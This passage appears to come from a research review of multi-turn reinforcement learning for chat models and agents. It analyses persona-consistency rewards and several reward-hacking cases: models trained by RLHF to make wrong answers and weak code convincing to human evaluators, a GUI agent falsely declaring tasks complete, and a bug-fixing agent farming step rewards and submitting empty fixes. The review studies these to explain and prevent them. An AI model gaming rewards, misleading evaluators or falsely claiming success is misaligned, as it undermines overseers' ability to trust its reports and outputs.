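The counselling reward model received the policy's earlier replies, but it isn't known to have been trained to check them for contradictions. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reward consistency directly. Its policy plays the human side of a conversation, as a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a teacher, or someone chatting with a stranger. Such user simulators are less useful for training and testing other models if they break character. A typical lapse is a depressed patient who becomes cheerful after a few turns of therapy.

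Training made the characters much more faithful to their descriptions, but the reward compared each reply only with the character's description, never with earlier replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about continuing to follow early instructions than about avoiding self-contradiction.

### Three measures of consistency

Each character has a written description, or persona, which the policy receives in its prompt. An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they conflict. $J$ denotes this verdict, $P$ the persona and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the policy's replies.

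*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of replies that fit the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, y_t)$$

The judge receives the persona and one reply at a time, without the rest of the conversation. It can therefore detect a break in character in the fiftieth reply as easily as in the first. But if the persona doesn't mention siblings, the judge can't detect the contradiction when a patient talks about a sister in one reply and claims to be an only child in another.

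Judging replies in isolation also misses some false claims. In one example, the untrained model was playing Ethan, who works at a brewery in Wisconsin, but it claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and work for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge marked that reply and the next as inconsistent, then accepted three more about the same invented non-profit because each would suit someone who cares about the environment. The conversation scored 0.6, although every reply relied on a false life story.

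*Line-to-line consistency* compares each reply with all the earlier ones:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(y_i, y_t)$$

Because of the minimum, a reply scores 1 only if it conflicts with no earlier reply by the same speaker. In practice, the judge reads the conversation so far and lists any of the speaker's earlier replies that clearly conflict with the new one. This measure could catch the patient with the vanishing sister, but because the judge doesn't receive the persona, it would miss an invented life story that the policy tells consistently.

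*Q&A consistency* uses five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the persona, each with a reference answer $a_k$. The policy answers them at each turn, and the score is the share of its answers $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ that match:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

The questions can show that a conversation has changed what the character claims to believe. They are a weaker check on the replies themselves, because the policy has the persona in its context when it answers them and could still speak out of character in the next line.

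Abdulhai and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of human raters. For prompt-to-line consistency, the ratings agreed in about 75% of cases for chat, 90% for students and 88% for patients. For Q&A consistency in chat, they agreed only half the time.

### Training characters to follow their personas

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It first learned to imitate simulated conversations produced by three models, including itself. The team then trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The reward for each reply was its prompt-to-line score. For comparison, they trained another copy with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from recorded replies, here labelled desirable or undesirable by the same judge.

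| Prompt-to-line consistency | Chat | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Imitation only | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| Imitation, then KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

According to the paper's summary, the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%". The nearest figure in the results is 58.5%, the relative rise in the chat score from 0.619 to 0.981. The share of inconsistent replies fell by much more than that, by 95% in chat (from 38.1% to 1.9%), 97% for students and 72% for patients.

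In chat, however, imitation alone reached 0.980, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The imitation data included conversations by Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already scored 0.955 on this task, so copying a more consistent model may have been enough. The evidence that the reward helps comes from the other two tasks, where PPO raised the imitation-trained model's score from 0.826 to 0.994 and from 0.561 to 0.904.

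These results are weaker evidence because the same judge and measure also supplied the reward. A policy can learn what one judge accepts without becoming more consistent by any other standard. Abdulhai and colleagues planned to evaluate the trained models on all three measures, but the paper reports the models' scores only for prompt-to-line consistency. It also states that human ratings of the PPO model's conversations support the improvement, but it doesn't include the ratings.

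The missing line-to-line scores matter most for the patient role. The original model scored 0.681 as a patient, meaning nearly a third of its replies conflicted with something it had said earlier. In chat it scored 0.992, so there was almost no self-contradiction to remove. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, tested on a small sample, scored 0.891 for line-to-line consistency as a patient but only 0.639 for prompt-to-line consistency. A more capable model may therefore contradict itself less without following its persona any better.

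Some of the judge's published verdicts are plainly wrong. In one student conversation that scored 0.4, the judge wrote in three of its five verdicts that the reply fitted the student's learning style, but then labeled the reply a contradiction. Some of the original model's measured inconsistency may therefore come from the judge's mistakes, and a policy could improve its score by writing replies that the judge is less likely to mislabel.

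In a more worrying example, the persona is a man with severe imposter syndrome who always attributes his success to luck. The judge rejected a reply in which he feels he is "on borrowed time", although that seems in character, and accepted a later one in which he has "just been lucky". If this is typical, the patient's safest strategy is to restate a listed symptom in every reply. A separate LLM judge rated the trained patient at 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity across ten conversations. Those low ratings would fit a patient who keeps making the same complaint, but the paper gives no ratings for the untrained patient for comparison.

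The results by length show whether the policy kept to the persona as the conversation moved away from it. These are the scores for patients:

| Lines in the conversation | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Imitation only | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.473 | 0.523 |
| Imitation, then KTO | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.877 |

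Abdulhai and colleagues describe the PPO model's consistency as stable or improving as conversations get longer. When it played a patient, its score fell by 0.076, but with about ten conversations at each length, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The original model's score fell by more than twice as much in the same task. But its score rose from 0.488 to 0.714 as chat conversations got longer, and barely changed when it played a student. If the original model simply lost track of its opening instructions as conversations grew, its scores should have fallen in all three tasks.

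The PPO result fits the recipe example from the theory section, where the policy gained by dropping the rule once it left the reward's input. The persona never leaves the judge's input, so the judge can notice a break from it at any turn. But KTO used the same judge, also with access to the persona, and made the patient worse. PPO trained the policy on new conversations it produced during training, while KTO trained it on recorded ones, so the training method evidently mattered as well as what was in the judge's input.

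### How repetition could satisfy a consistency reward

A developer might try to reduce self-contradiction by using line-to-line consistency as the reward. A policy that repeats one safe sentence throughout the conversation would then get a perfect score, because a reply can't contradict an exact copy of itself.

A policy that keeps saying new things becomes more likely to contradict itself with each reply. Suppose each new reply has a 1% chance of conflicting with each earlier reply, independently. The $t$-th reply then has a probability of $0.99^{t-1}$ of conflicting with none of them. The expected score is 0.975 in a ten-line conversation, where the policy speaks five times, and 0.863 in a sixty-line conversation, where it speaks thirty times. A policy that repeats itself scores 1 at both lengths, so this reward favors repetition more strongly in longer conversations.

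The paper reports no training runs with this reward, so we don't know whether a policy would learn the trick. The untrained models give some grounds for concern. For both Llama and Mistral, line-to-line consistency increased with conversation length, the opposite of what the calculation predicts for a speaker who keeps making fresh claims. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that consistency was really declining, but that the out-of-persona replies agreed with one another. They also found that Llama's dialogue was much more varied than Mistral's. When playing a patient, Mistral scored 0.964 on line-to-line consistency and Llama scored 0.681, as we would expect if less varied speech is easier to keep consistent.

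In one of their transcripts, an untrained model plays Deborah, who has lived in West Virginia all her life. Her conversation partner praises the parks and trails around Duluth, Minnesota. Deborah repeats her partner's sentence word for word in her third, fourth and fifth replies, as if she lived there too. The prompt-to-line score is 0.4, because the judge flagged the wrong city. But none of her five replies clearly conflicts with another, so the line-to-line score should be close to perfect.

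The repetition in that transcript appeared without any consistency reward, so a reward would only have to make it more common. The policy trained by Gandhi and colleagues, which copied recent turns word for word, shows that an LLM judge can score copying highly.

Combining the two measures would help with Deborah, whose repeated sentence contradicts her persona. It wouldn't help with the man who has imposter syndrome, since he could attribute his success to luck thirty times in a row and score perfectly on both. The reward would also need to increase with new information or decrease with repetition. Abdulhai and colleagues leave training on several measures at once to future work. They also admit that their method may penalise justified changes, and it would be unrealistic for a patient never to be allowed to improve.

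### Preferences between whole conversations

A developer can ask which of two complete conversations is better, instead of scoring replies for a particular fault. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to train on such comparisons. They argue that a rater often can't judge a reply, such as a clarifying question, without seeing the rest of the conversation.

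In their main task, Education Dialogue, the policy teaches a topic to a simulated student without knowing how the student prefers to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra chose between pairs of complete lessons based on whether the teaching was clear and enthusiastic and whether the student felt free to take part. The team used Gemini's choices to train a preference model, which estimates the probability that one lesson is better than another.

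The algorithm, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), generates two conversations from the same starting point and compares them. For each reply $y$ to a history $h$, it estimates $Q_k(h,y)$, the probability that a conversation continuing from that reply would beat one by the current policy $\pi_k$, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then updates the policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_k(y \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_k(h,y)}$$

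Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. To see where this leads, suppose the policy has stopped changing, so that $\pi_{k+1} = \pi_k = \pi$. Dividing both sides by $\pi^{1-\alpha\eta}$ and taking the root of order $\alpha\eta$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid h)\,e^{Q(h,y)/\alpha}$$

This is the exponential tilt from the theory section, with the chance of winning the whole comparison replacing the reward for one reply. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no other policy would be preferred to it once the penalty is included. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this equilibrium when the algorithm can store a separate value for every situation. Their experiments used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

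The study compared whole-conversation training with two single-turn baselines. In the first, a rater chose between two replies to the same conversation history and was told to consider how each would affect the whole conversation. In the second, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply and had the rater compare the finished conversations.

With a 770-million-parameter policy, ordinary RLHF on whole conversations won 54.8% of comparisons against the first baseline, and the best version of MTPO won 72.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rates were 82% and about 95%. Once again, the same model, here Gemini Ultra, supplied the training preferences and judged the comparisons.

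The second baseline's rater could see how each conversation ended, but the resulting policy did no better than the first baseline, winning 48.5% of comparisons against it under a smaller judge. Whole-conversation RLHF beat the second baseline in 59.2% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of how a conversation will end become inaccurate as the policy changes, and that comparing two replies to the same history never shows whether a different opening would have been better. If they are right, showing the rater the whole conversation is not enough unless training also uses its ratings to compare whole conversations.

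In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. MTPO, which learned only from comparisons between conversations, scored 58.6 for price, about the same as the 58.4 scored by a policy that received the price itself as its reward. RLHF trained on the same comparisons scored 53.2.

None of this measures contradiction. Gemini Ultra's instructions didn't mention consistency, so a teacher could win by being livelier while contradicting itself just as often. The policies were also T5 models that were small even for 2024. REFUEL, a method from the same year covered in a later section, used conversations that the policy generated itself. Since then, researchers have applied multi-turn training to larger chat models, including the 8-billion-parameter character models above and the counselling model, which still exploited its reward model when training covered four replies.

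### Simulating the next turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reply's value by simulating what would follow it. If $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation, the reward for reply $y$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,y)}\big[R^*(h, y, f \mid g)\big]$$

where MR stands for multiturn-aware reward and $R^*$ scores the conversation as a whole. That score adds success at the task to a mark between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge for qualities such as engagement, then subtracts up to 1 for length. To estimate the average, the team simulated three continuations of each candidate reply, up to two turns ahead, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

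Wu and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, including MTPO by Shani and colleagues, which they say learn correlations from completed conversations. That is unfair to MTPO, which generates new conversations with the current policy and estimates the effect of each reply. The multiturn-aware reward is itself a kind of $Q$ value. The practical difference is that Wu and colleagues simulate the rest of the conversation separately for each candidate reply, while MTPO trains a second network to predict how conversations will turn out.

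The tests of the method covered writing documents, coding and solving mathematics problems with a simulated user. The policy was a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the method's best overall version with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

| | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
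| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document writing | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity in coding | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Interactivity in mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the better of the two untrained options. The absolute gains are small, at two percentage points for code and four for mathematics. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward also included an LLM judge's rating of engagement.

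In an ablation on the document task, Wu and colleagues varied how many future turns the reward covered, from none to three, and kept the score's ingredients the same. Looking further ahead generally improved the documents, shortened the conversations and raised interactivity, and the team chose two turns to limit computation. The comparison changes almost nothing except what the reward covers, and it supports their claim that ignoring later turns harms a policy.

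In the coding task, for example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another is a question about which options the user wants. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated the code higher because it looked more complete. Once the reward included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answer led to a correct function.

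The history didn't yet include the user's preferences when the judge preferred the code, so the judge hadn't missed anything in it. The ablation therefore doesn't test whether a reward that misses earlier messages trains a policy to forget or contradict them.

Looking ahead didn't eliminate repeated questions either. In a study where 201 people each wrote documents with one of the three models, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. But one participant complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". Someone who used the prompted model had a similar complaint, so the multi-turn reward may not have caused the problem.

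The length penalty did little to discourage repeated questions. In the document task, it was 0.0001 per token, so a repeated question and its answer, at 60 tokens together, would lower the reward by 0.006. If the question made the assistant seem even slightly more engaged, the judge's score could rise by more than that.

The simulated user may also have made questions look more valuable than they usually are. It was instructed to be vague at first and to save effort, so a policy would generally benefit from asking for details. Wu and colleagues later tested the coding version of their model on questions about short stories, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

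### Separating the remedy from the cause

The improvement in the simulated patients doesn't show why the original model broke character. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that earlier RLHF had made it too cheerful to play someone with depression. If so, the earlier reward could have been based on the whole conversation and still favoured cheerfulness. In chat, imitation corrected most of the lapses without any reward, but it could have done so whatever their cause.

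Researchers could adapt the experiment for the direct test described in the first section, which changes only how much the judge reads. They would run PPO twice, each time starting from the imitation-trained patient, which broke character in about 44% of its replies. The same judge would score general quality and fit with the persona in both runs, but in the second it would lose access to the persona after the tenth line. People, or a judge not used in training, would count breaks in character after that point.

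Exploitation would push the rate well above 44% in the second run but not in the first. The rate might instead fall in both runs, because a patient who learns to stay in character for the first ten lines may also stay in character afterwards.

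## Rewards computed from part of the record

Four published cases come close to the direct test of exploitation described in the first section, because their designers built rewards that covered only part of what mattered. One team trained models to answer single questions about stories and to write short programs, another trained a model to rewrite search queries, and two more trained agents to operate software over many steps. None of the cases involved a conversation with a user.

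### Persuasive wrong answers

The best-known and most disputed case comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, had to choose an option and argue for it. It first learned to imitate example arguments and then trained with PPO against a reward model. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the arguments for them, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

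Thirty-five people then judged the answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer.

The same team trained a second model to write programs. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, although each problem had 34 tests on average. Ten students judged these programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

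| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The wrong answers had become more convincing, as in the deceptive inflation described in the theory section.

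The team also trained policies on true correctness. These policies got more answers right, and people's tendency to accept their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused most of the increase. But a reward for correctness ignores the quality of the argument, and people often marked these policies' answers to the story questions as "unsure" because the explanations were poor. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of reward mattered, but it doesn't show that the missing passage mattered.

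### What the reward model and the policy received

Researchers who had planned to build on the experiment later examined its code and found that, during training, the reward model received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of an average passage. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened story was enough to answer the question, its answer was no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

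The critics complained that the paper never mentions these restrictions. That is a little unfair, since an appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the appendix also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy the opening, so a reader couldn't have worked out what each model received.

The reward model had no story to check against, so it could favour a convincing argument but had little means of telling a right answer from a wrong one. The policy usually couldn't tell either. When the critics re-ran the original code, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. The starting model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time, and training on a reward that couldn't check the answer did nothing to discourage that kind of bias.

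The critics then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, revised the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They used only the general reward model.

| Set-up | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | About chance, slightly below its starting level | Yes |
| Newer model and revised prompts, with the story still withheld or cut | Little better than chance | No |
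| Newer model, revised prompts and full story | Above 70% | No |

They concluded that flaws in the set-up had probably produced much of the original result. The last row supports this conclusion for the question-answering task. When both the policy and the reward model could read the story, the policy learned to answer correctly instead of bluffing.

The middle row is harder to interpret. The critics counted reward hacking as absent because accuracy no longer fell, but the original claim was that wrong answers became more convincing to people while accuracy stayed roughly flat. Accuracy was roughly flat in the middle run too, and the critics didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether its wrong answers became more convincing. The run shows only that withholding the story didn't reliably make accuracy worse.

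Between the middle row and the last, the policy and the reward model also both gained access to the story. The policy would still have been guessing at most questions if only the reward model had received it, and the reward would still have favoured whichever argument sounded better if only the policy had. Running those two versions would show how much of the damage came from the reward's limited view. The critics also didn't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the revised prompts. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, which partly explains why these comparisons are missing.

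The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent human evaluators who don't have time to check a long article. This is a fair point, since the people in the study would have had to read about 1,250 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed, to finish 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The team added that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still called the deception unintended, because they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

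That reply justifies withholding part of the story from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the policy. Hurried evaluators are a normal part of training chat models. It is much less normal for a policy to have to answer questions about a story it mostly hasn't received, and this leaves it few honest ways to raise its score. Some did exist, since the policy trained on true correctness improved. If that policy received the same shortened stories, the openings or the answer options must have contained useful clues.

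The programming result is better supported. The critics found that the code had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They made only small checks of this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Here the reward covered two easy tests out of 34, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Of the cases in this section, this one comes closest to a policy concentrating its good behaviour in the part that the reward covers. The evaluators' tests weren't in the training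 data, so the policy had learned to pass the kind of test that people write, not just two particular tests. A mediocre programmer's code would also pass easy tests and fail hard ones, but approval rose by 14 points with almost no gain in correctness, which suggests exploitation.

### A query rewriter that reached its length limit

The reward can also miss the fact that an output is unfinished. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a model at TikTok that rewrites video searches. It takes the user's query and the last video the user watched, and writes a more specific query of at most 30 tokens. The reward comes from the model that the search engine already uses to judge how relevant a video is to a query:

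$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is the rewrite's average relevance to videos that users tended to click, $S_{\text{neg}}$ is its relevance to videos they tended to ignore, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ is its relevance to five random videos. The system keeps the result between 0.05 and 20. For each search, the model writes thirty candidates, and training makes the two highest-scoring candidates more likely than the two lowest-scoring.

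During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer week to week, and a sharply rising share of them hit the 30-token limit. Even so, the reward-based measures kept improving. The team noticed the problem only because it was also tracking length and the share of truncated rewrites.

One cause was hedging, where a rewrite covers several possible meanings of a search. Suppose a user watches a guitar lesson and searches for "how to tune". A rewrite that mentions guitars, ukuleles and pianos shares words with more videos than one that mentions only guitars, and the relevance model mildly favoured shared words. The videos people clicked usually covered more of the possible meanings than the ones they ignored, so hedging raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ while hardly changing $S_{\text{neg}}$.

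The other cause was the 30-token limit. The relevance model scored each rewrite cut to that length, because the search engine would use the same cut version. A rewrite that broke off mid-phrase could therefore score as well as a finished one. Wen and colleagues describe this as making text beyond the limit invisible to the reward. But the rewriting model also stopped writing at the limit, so there was no hidden text in which it could misbehave, and the reward missed only that the rewrite was unfinished.

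The reward therefore encouraged hedging, which made the rewrites longer, and did not penalise the cut when they reached the limit. As with the missing dairy rule, what the reward missed mattered only because the reward also encouraged something that led the policy there.

To correct both problems, Wen and colleagues added two penalties:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \times \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,c}$$

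$L$ is the length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 if it didn't. A rewrite that hits the limit loses about 3% of its reward. This small loss can matter when training compares thirty similar candidates.

The team then trained two versions on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without, and tested both on the following week.

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
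|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Rewrites cut off by the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The full reward, as Wen and colleagues define it, includes the penalties, so having fewer cut-off rewrites would raise it by about 1.3% even if nothing else changed. That is nearly all of the 1.35% gain they present as a benefit of the penalties. The rise in relevance to clicked videos is better evidence of improvement, but if the base reward barely changed, relevance to the ignored videos probably rose by a similar proportion.

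This comparison changes only the reward, which few of the other studies do. It still can't show how much the blind spot contributed, because the team introduced both penalties at the same time, and a direct penalty on cut-off rewrites would reduce them whatever their cause. The paper also doesn't give the share of cut-off rewrites at the start of the pilot, so we can't measure the increase that first alerted the team.

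### An agent that declared its task complete

An agent that works in steps can sometimes choose which step the reward covers. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to navigate between simulated app screens, for example from page 54 to page 171. At each step the agent received a screenshot and a text record of its previous steps, and could either click something or choose "complete".

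In one run, the average length of the agent's output fell sharply early in training while its reward rose quickly. The agent had learned to choose "complete" too early or too often. The paper attributes this to a reward that depended mainly on the final turn. The agent could reach that turn sooner by choosing "complete" and skipping clicks that the task required. The researchers then removed most of the "complete" actions and left the agent with clicks. After that, output length stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. The paper describes the curves from before and after this change without giving figures for them.

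The paper's reward for this kind of training doesn't match the account of the faulty run. It gives 1 point for reaching the target screen and nothing otherwise, so an agent that stopped on the wrong screen would earn nothing. The run may have used something closer to the paper's single-step reward, which has four parts worth a point each. Under that reward, an agent that chooses "complete" on any screen automatically earns the point for clicking in the right place, and it earns another if its explanation mentions the target page.

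If that guess is right, the timing of the reward didn't cause the problem. A point for reaching the target also comes only at the end, but the program awards it by checking which screen the agent is on, so a false claim of success can't earn it. A reward can ignore most of an episode without encouraging this shortcut, as long as it checks the result.

The agent also got rid of the unscored turns, rather than working carelessly in them and carefully in the scored one. A chat model has less opportunity to do this because the user usually decides when to stop, although a model can say goodbye too soon, as Meta's chatbot did.

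Later figures from the same project show a different gap, between training reward and evaluation score. Averaged over several multi-turn training runs, the reward rose from 0.394 to 0.745, while the score on a separate evaluation rose only from 63.5 to 64.4. The environment reserves some screens for testing, so the agent may simply have learned routes that did not help elsewhere.

### Step rewards that outweighed the goal

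Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. Their reward covered every step as well as the outcome, and the rewards for steps outweighed the reward for the outcome. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs in at most fifteen turns, using commands to search, read and edit files and a final command to submit the work.

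The outcome reward was 10 for a fix that passed its tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting without changing anything, and −2 for not submitting. Each step could also earn 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a command that ran, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool. With $r_t$ as the reward for step $t$, the total was

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + g\sum_t r_t$$

In the ordinary version $g$ is always 1, so all the rewards simply add up. In the gated version $g$ is 1 only if the agent submits a change to the code, and otherwise it is 0. (The printed formula would also cancel the step rewards for a fix that fails its tests, but the paper's explanation describes the looser rule.)

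A few totals show what these rules encourage in an agent that can't fix the bug, if every step earns the full 0.4.

| Behaviour | Summed rewards | Gated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Run fifteen valid commands and never submit | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Submit no change at turn 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Submit a failed fix at turn 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Submit a failed fix at turn 15 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With summed rewards, an honest but unsuccessful attempt at turn 5 earns half as much as fifteen turns of pointless commands. A working fix would earn far more than either, but the starting model produced one for only about 0.2% of the bugs, so it almost never received that reward during training.

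The team tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The results below are averages over three random seeds.

| | Start | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards: agent submitted | 47.6% | 19.4% | 12.4% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Summed rewards: agent changed the code and submitted | 19.6% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards: agent submitted | 47.6% | 67.0% | 79.0% | 93.8% | 80.6% |
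| Gated rewards: agent changed the code and submitted | 19.6% | 23.8% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 17.2% |

As submissions collapsed under summed rewards, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, which is the widening gap expected when a policy exploits its reward. The agent started from the same model in both cases, so neither its earlier training nor its limits can explain why the two sets of curves moved in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty, which had been making training unstable, and removing it may have made the collapse worse.

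In one of the failed attempts, the agent spent at least nine turns searching for and opening files, although the bug report had already given the faulty file's location and was in the agent's input at every turn. This is similar to asking a user for an order number again. Weak memory could explain the searches, but so could the reward, since each unnecessary search earned up to 0.4 when rewards were summed. The transcript alone can't show which explanation is right.

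The gate that Sun and colleagues present as a remedy did stop the collapse, but the agent learned to submit more often without changing anything. It did this in 28.0% of attempts at the start (47.6% minus 19.6%) and in 71.4% after 75 steps of gated training. The reward deducts 1 point for an empty submission and 2 for no submission, so a model that seldom manages to edit the code can gain a point just by submitting. Empty submissions account for most of the improvement in completion, and the share of bugs fixed stayed at 0.2%.

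The gate helped more on a smaller test of fifty crashes in the Linux operating system. The share of attempts in which the agent changed the code rose from 12% to 42%, although none of the changes worked. Empty submissions also rose, from 10% to 44%.

The team also tried different thresholds for the gate. With no gate, both completion and code changes had fallen to zero after 75 steps. When step rewards counted only after a working fix, the agent improved more slowly than when they counted after any submission. Step rewards therefore helped somewhat, as long as the agent couldn't collect them without submitting.

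The reward in this experiment could use the whole record, including the outcome. But each step reward scored one command regardless of whether it helped, and together the step rewards outweighed the part based on the outcome. A conversation-level reward could fail in the same way if a developer combined a single judgement of the whole conversation with a bonus for the tone of each message.

### The same pattern in conversation

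In a chat model, the equivalent would be a policy that follows an instruction while the reward covers it and drops it afterwards, as in the six-turn recipe example. A brief search found no conversational experiment showing this, though one may exist. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) has the closest design. It compares matched policies for defending a chat model against misuse, which differ only in how many later turns count towards each decision. Longer windows added little, however, and the policies always received the whole conversation. In the multi-turn counselling run in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the reward model scored all of the policy's replies, so the policy had no unscored turns in which to behave worse.

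The results from agents and programs may not carry over to chat models, because a policy can limit its good behaviour to the rewarded parts only if it can predict which parts those are. The screen agent could decide which turn was last, and the programs faced the same easy kind of test every time. A chat model rewarded only for its final reply usually can't predict which reply will be final, so it has an incentive to be careful in all of them. But if every training conversation has the same length, say four replies, the policy can learn that only the fourth is rewarded, because the earlier replies are in its input.

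The same reasoning suggests that developers who can't afford to score every turn could choose the scored turns at random and give the judge the full history for each. If the judge scores two turns out of six, a violation at any turn has a one-in-three chance of lowering the reward, so the policy gains nothing by moving its violations to a particular turn. The rewards would be noisier, and a judge that reads long histories badly would still miss violations.

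Researchers could detect this pattern with few conversations by training one policy with a short window and another with the full history. Suppose that, as in the recipe example, the short-window policy broke the instruction 45% of the time at the first turn beyond its window, and the full-history policy broke it 10% of the time at the same turn. About 25 conversations with each policy would then give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For a rarer failure, with rates of 7% and 1%, they would need about 170 with each. Training the two policies would cost far more than running the test.

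## Training on single turns as the cause

A chat model might drop an early instruction because its training data contained few replies that obeyed an instruction from ten messages earlier. Or the data might have included many long conversations, all written by people or other models, so that the model never practised continuing from its own earlier replies. Either gap could cause failures late in a conversation even if the reward were perfect. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than the claim that policies exploit the reward model, by changing the training conversations and keeping the reward the same.

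### Llama 2's forgotten instructions

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chat models, reports that the first RLHF versions tended to stop following an opening instruction after a few turns. For example, a user might ask the model to act as a public figure, and it would soon go back to responding as an ordinary assistant.

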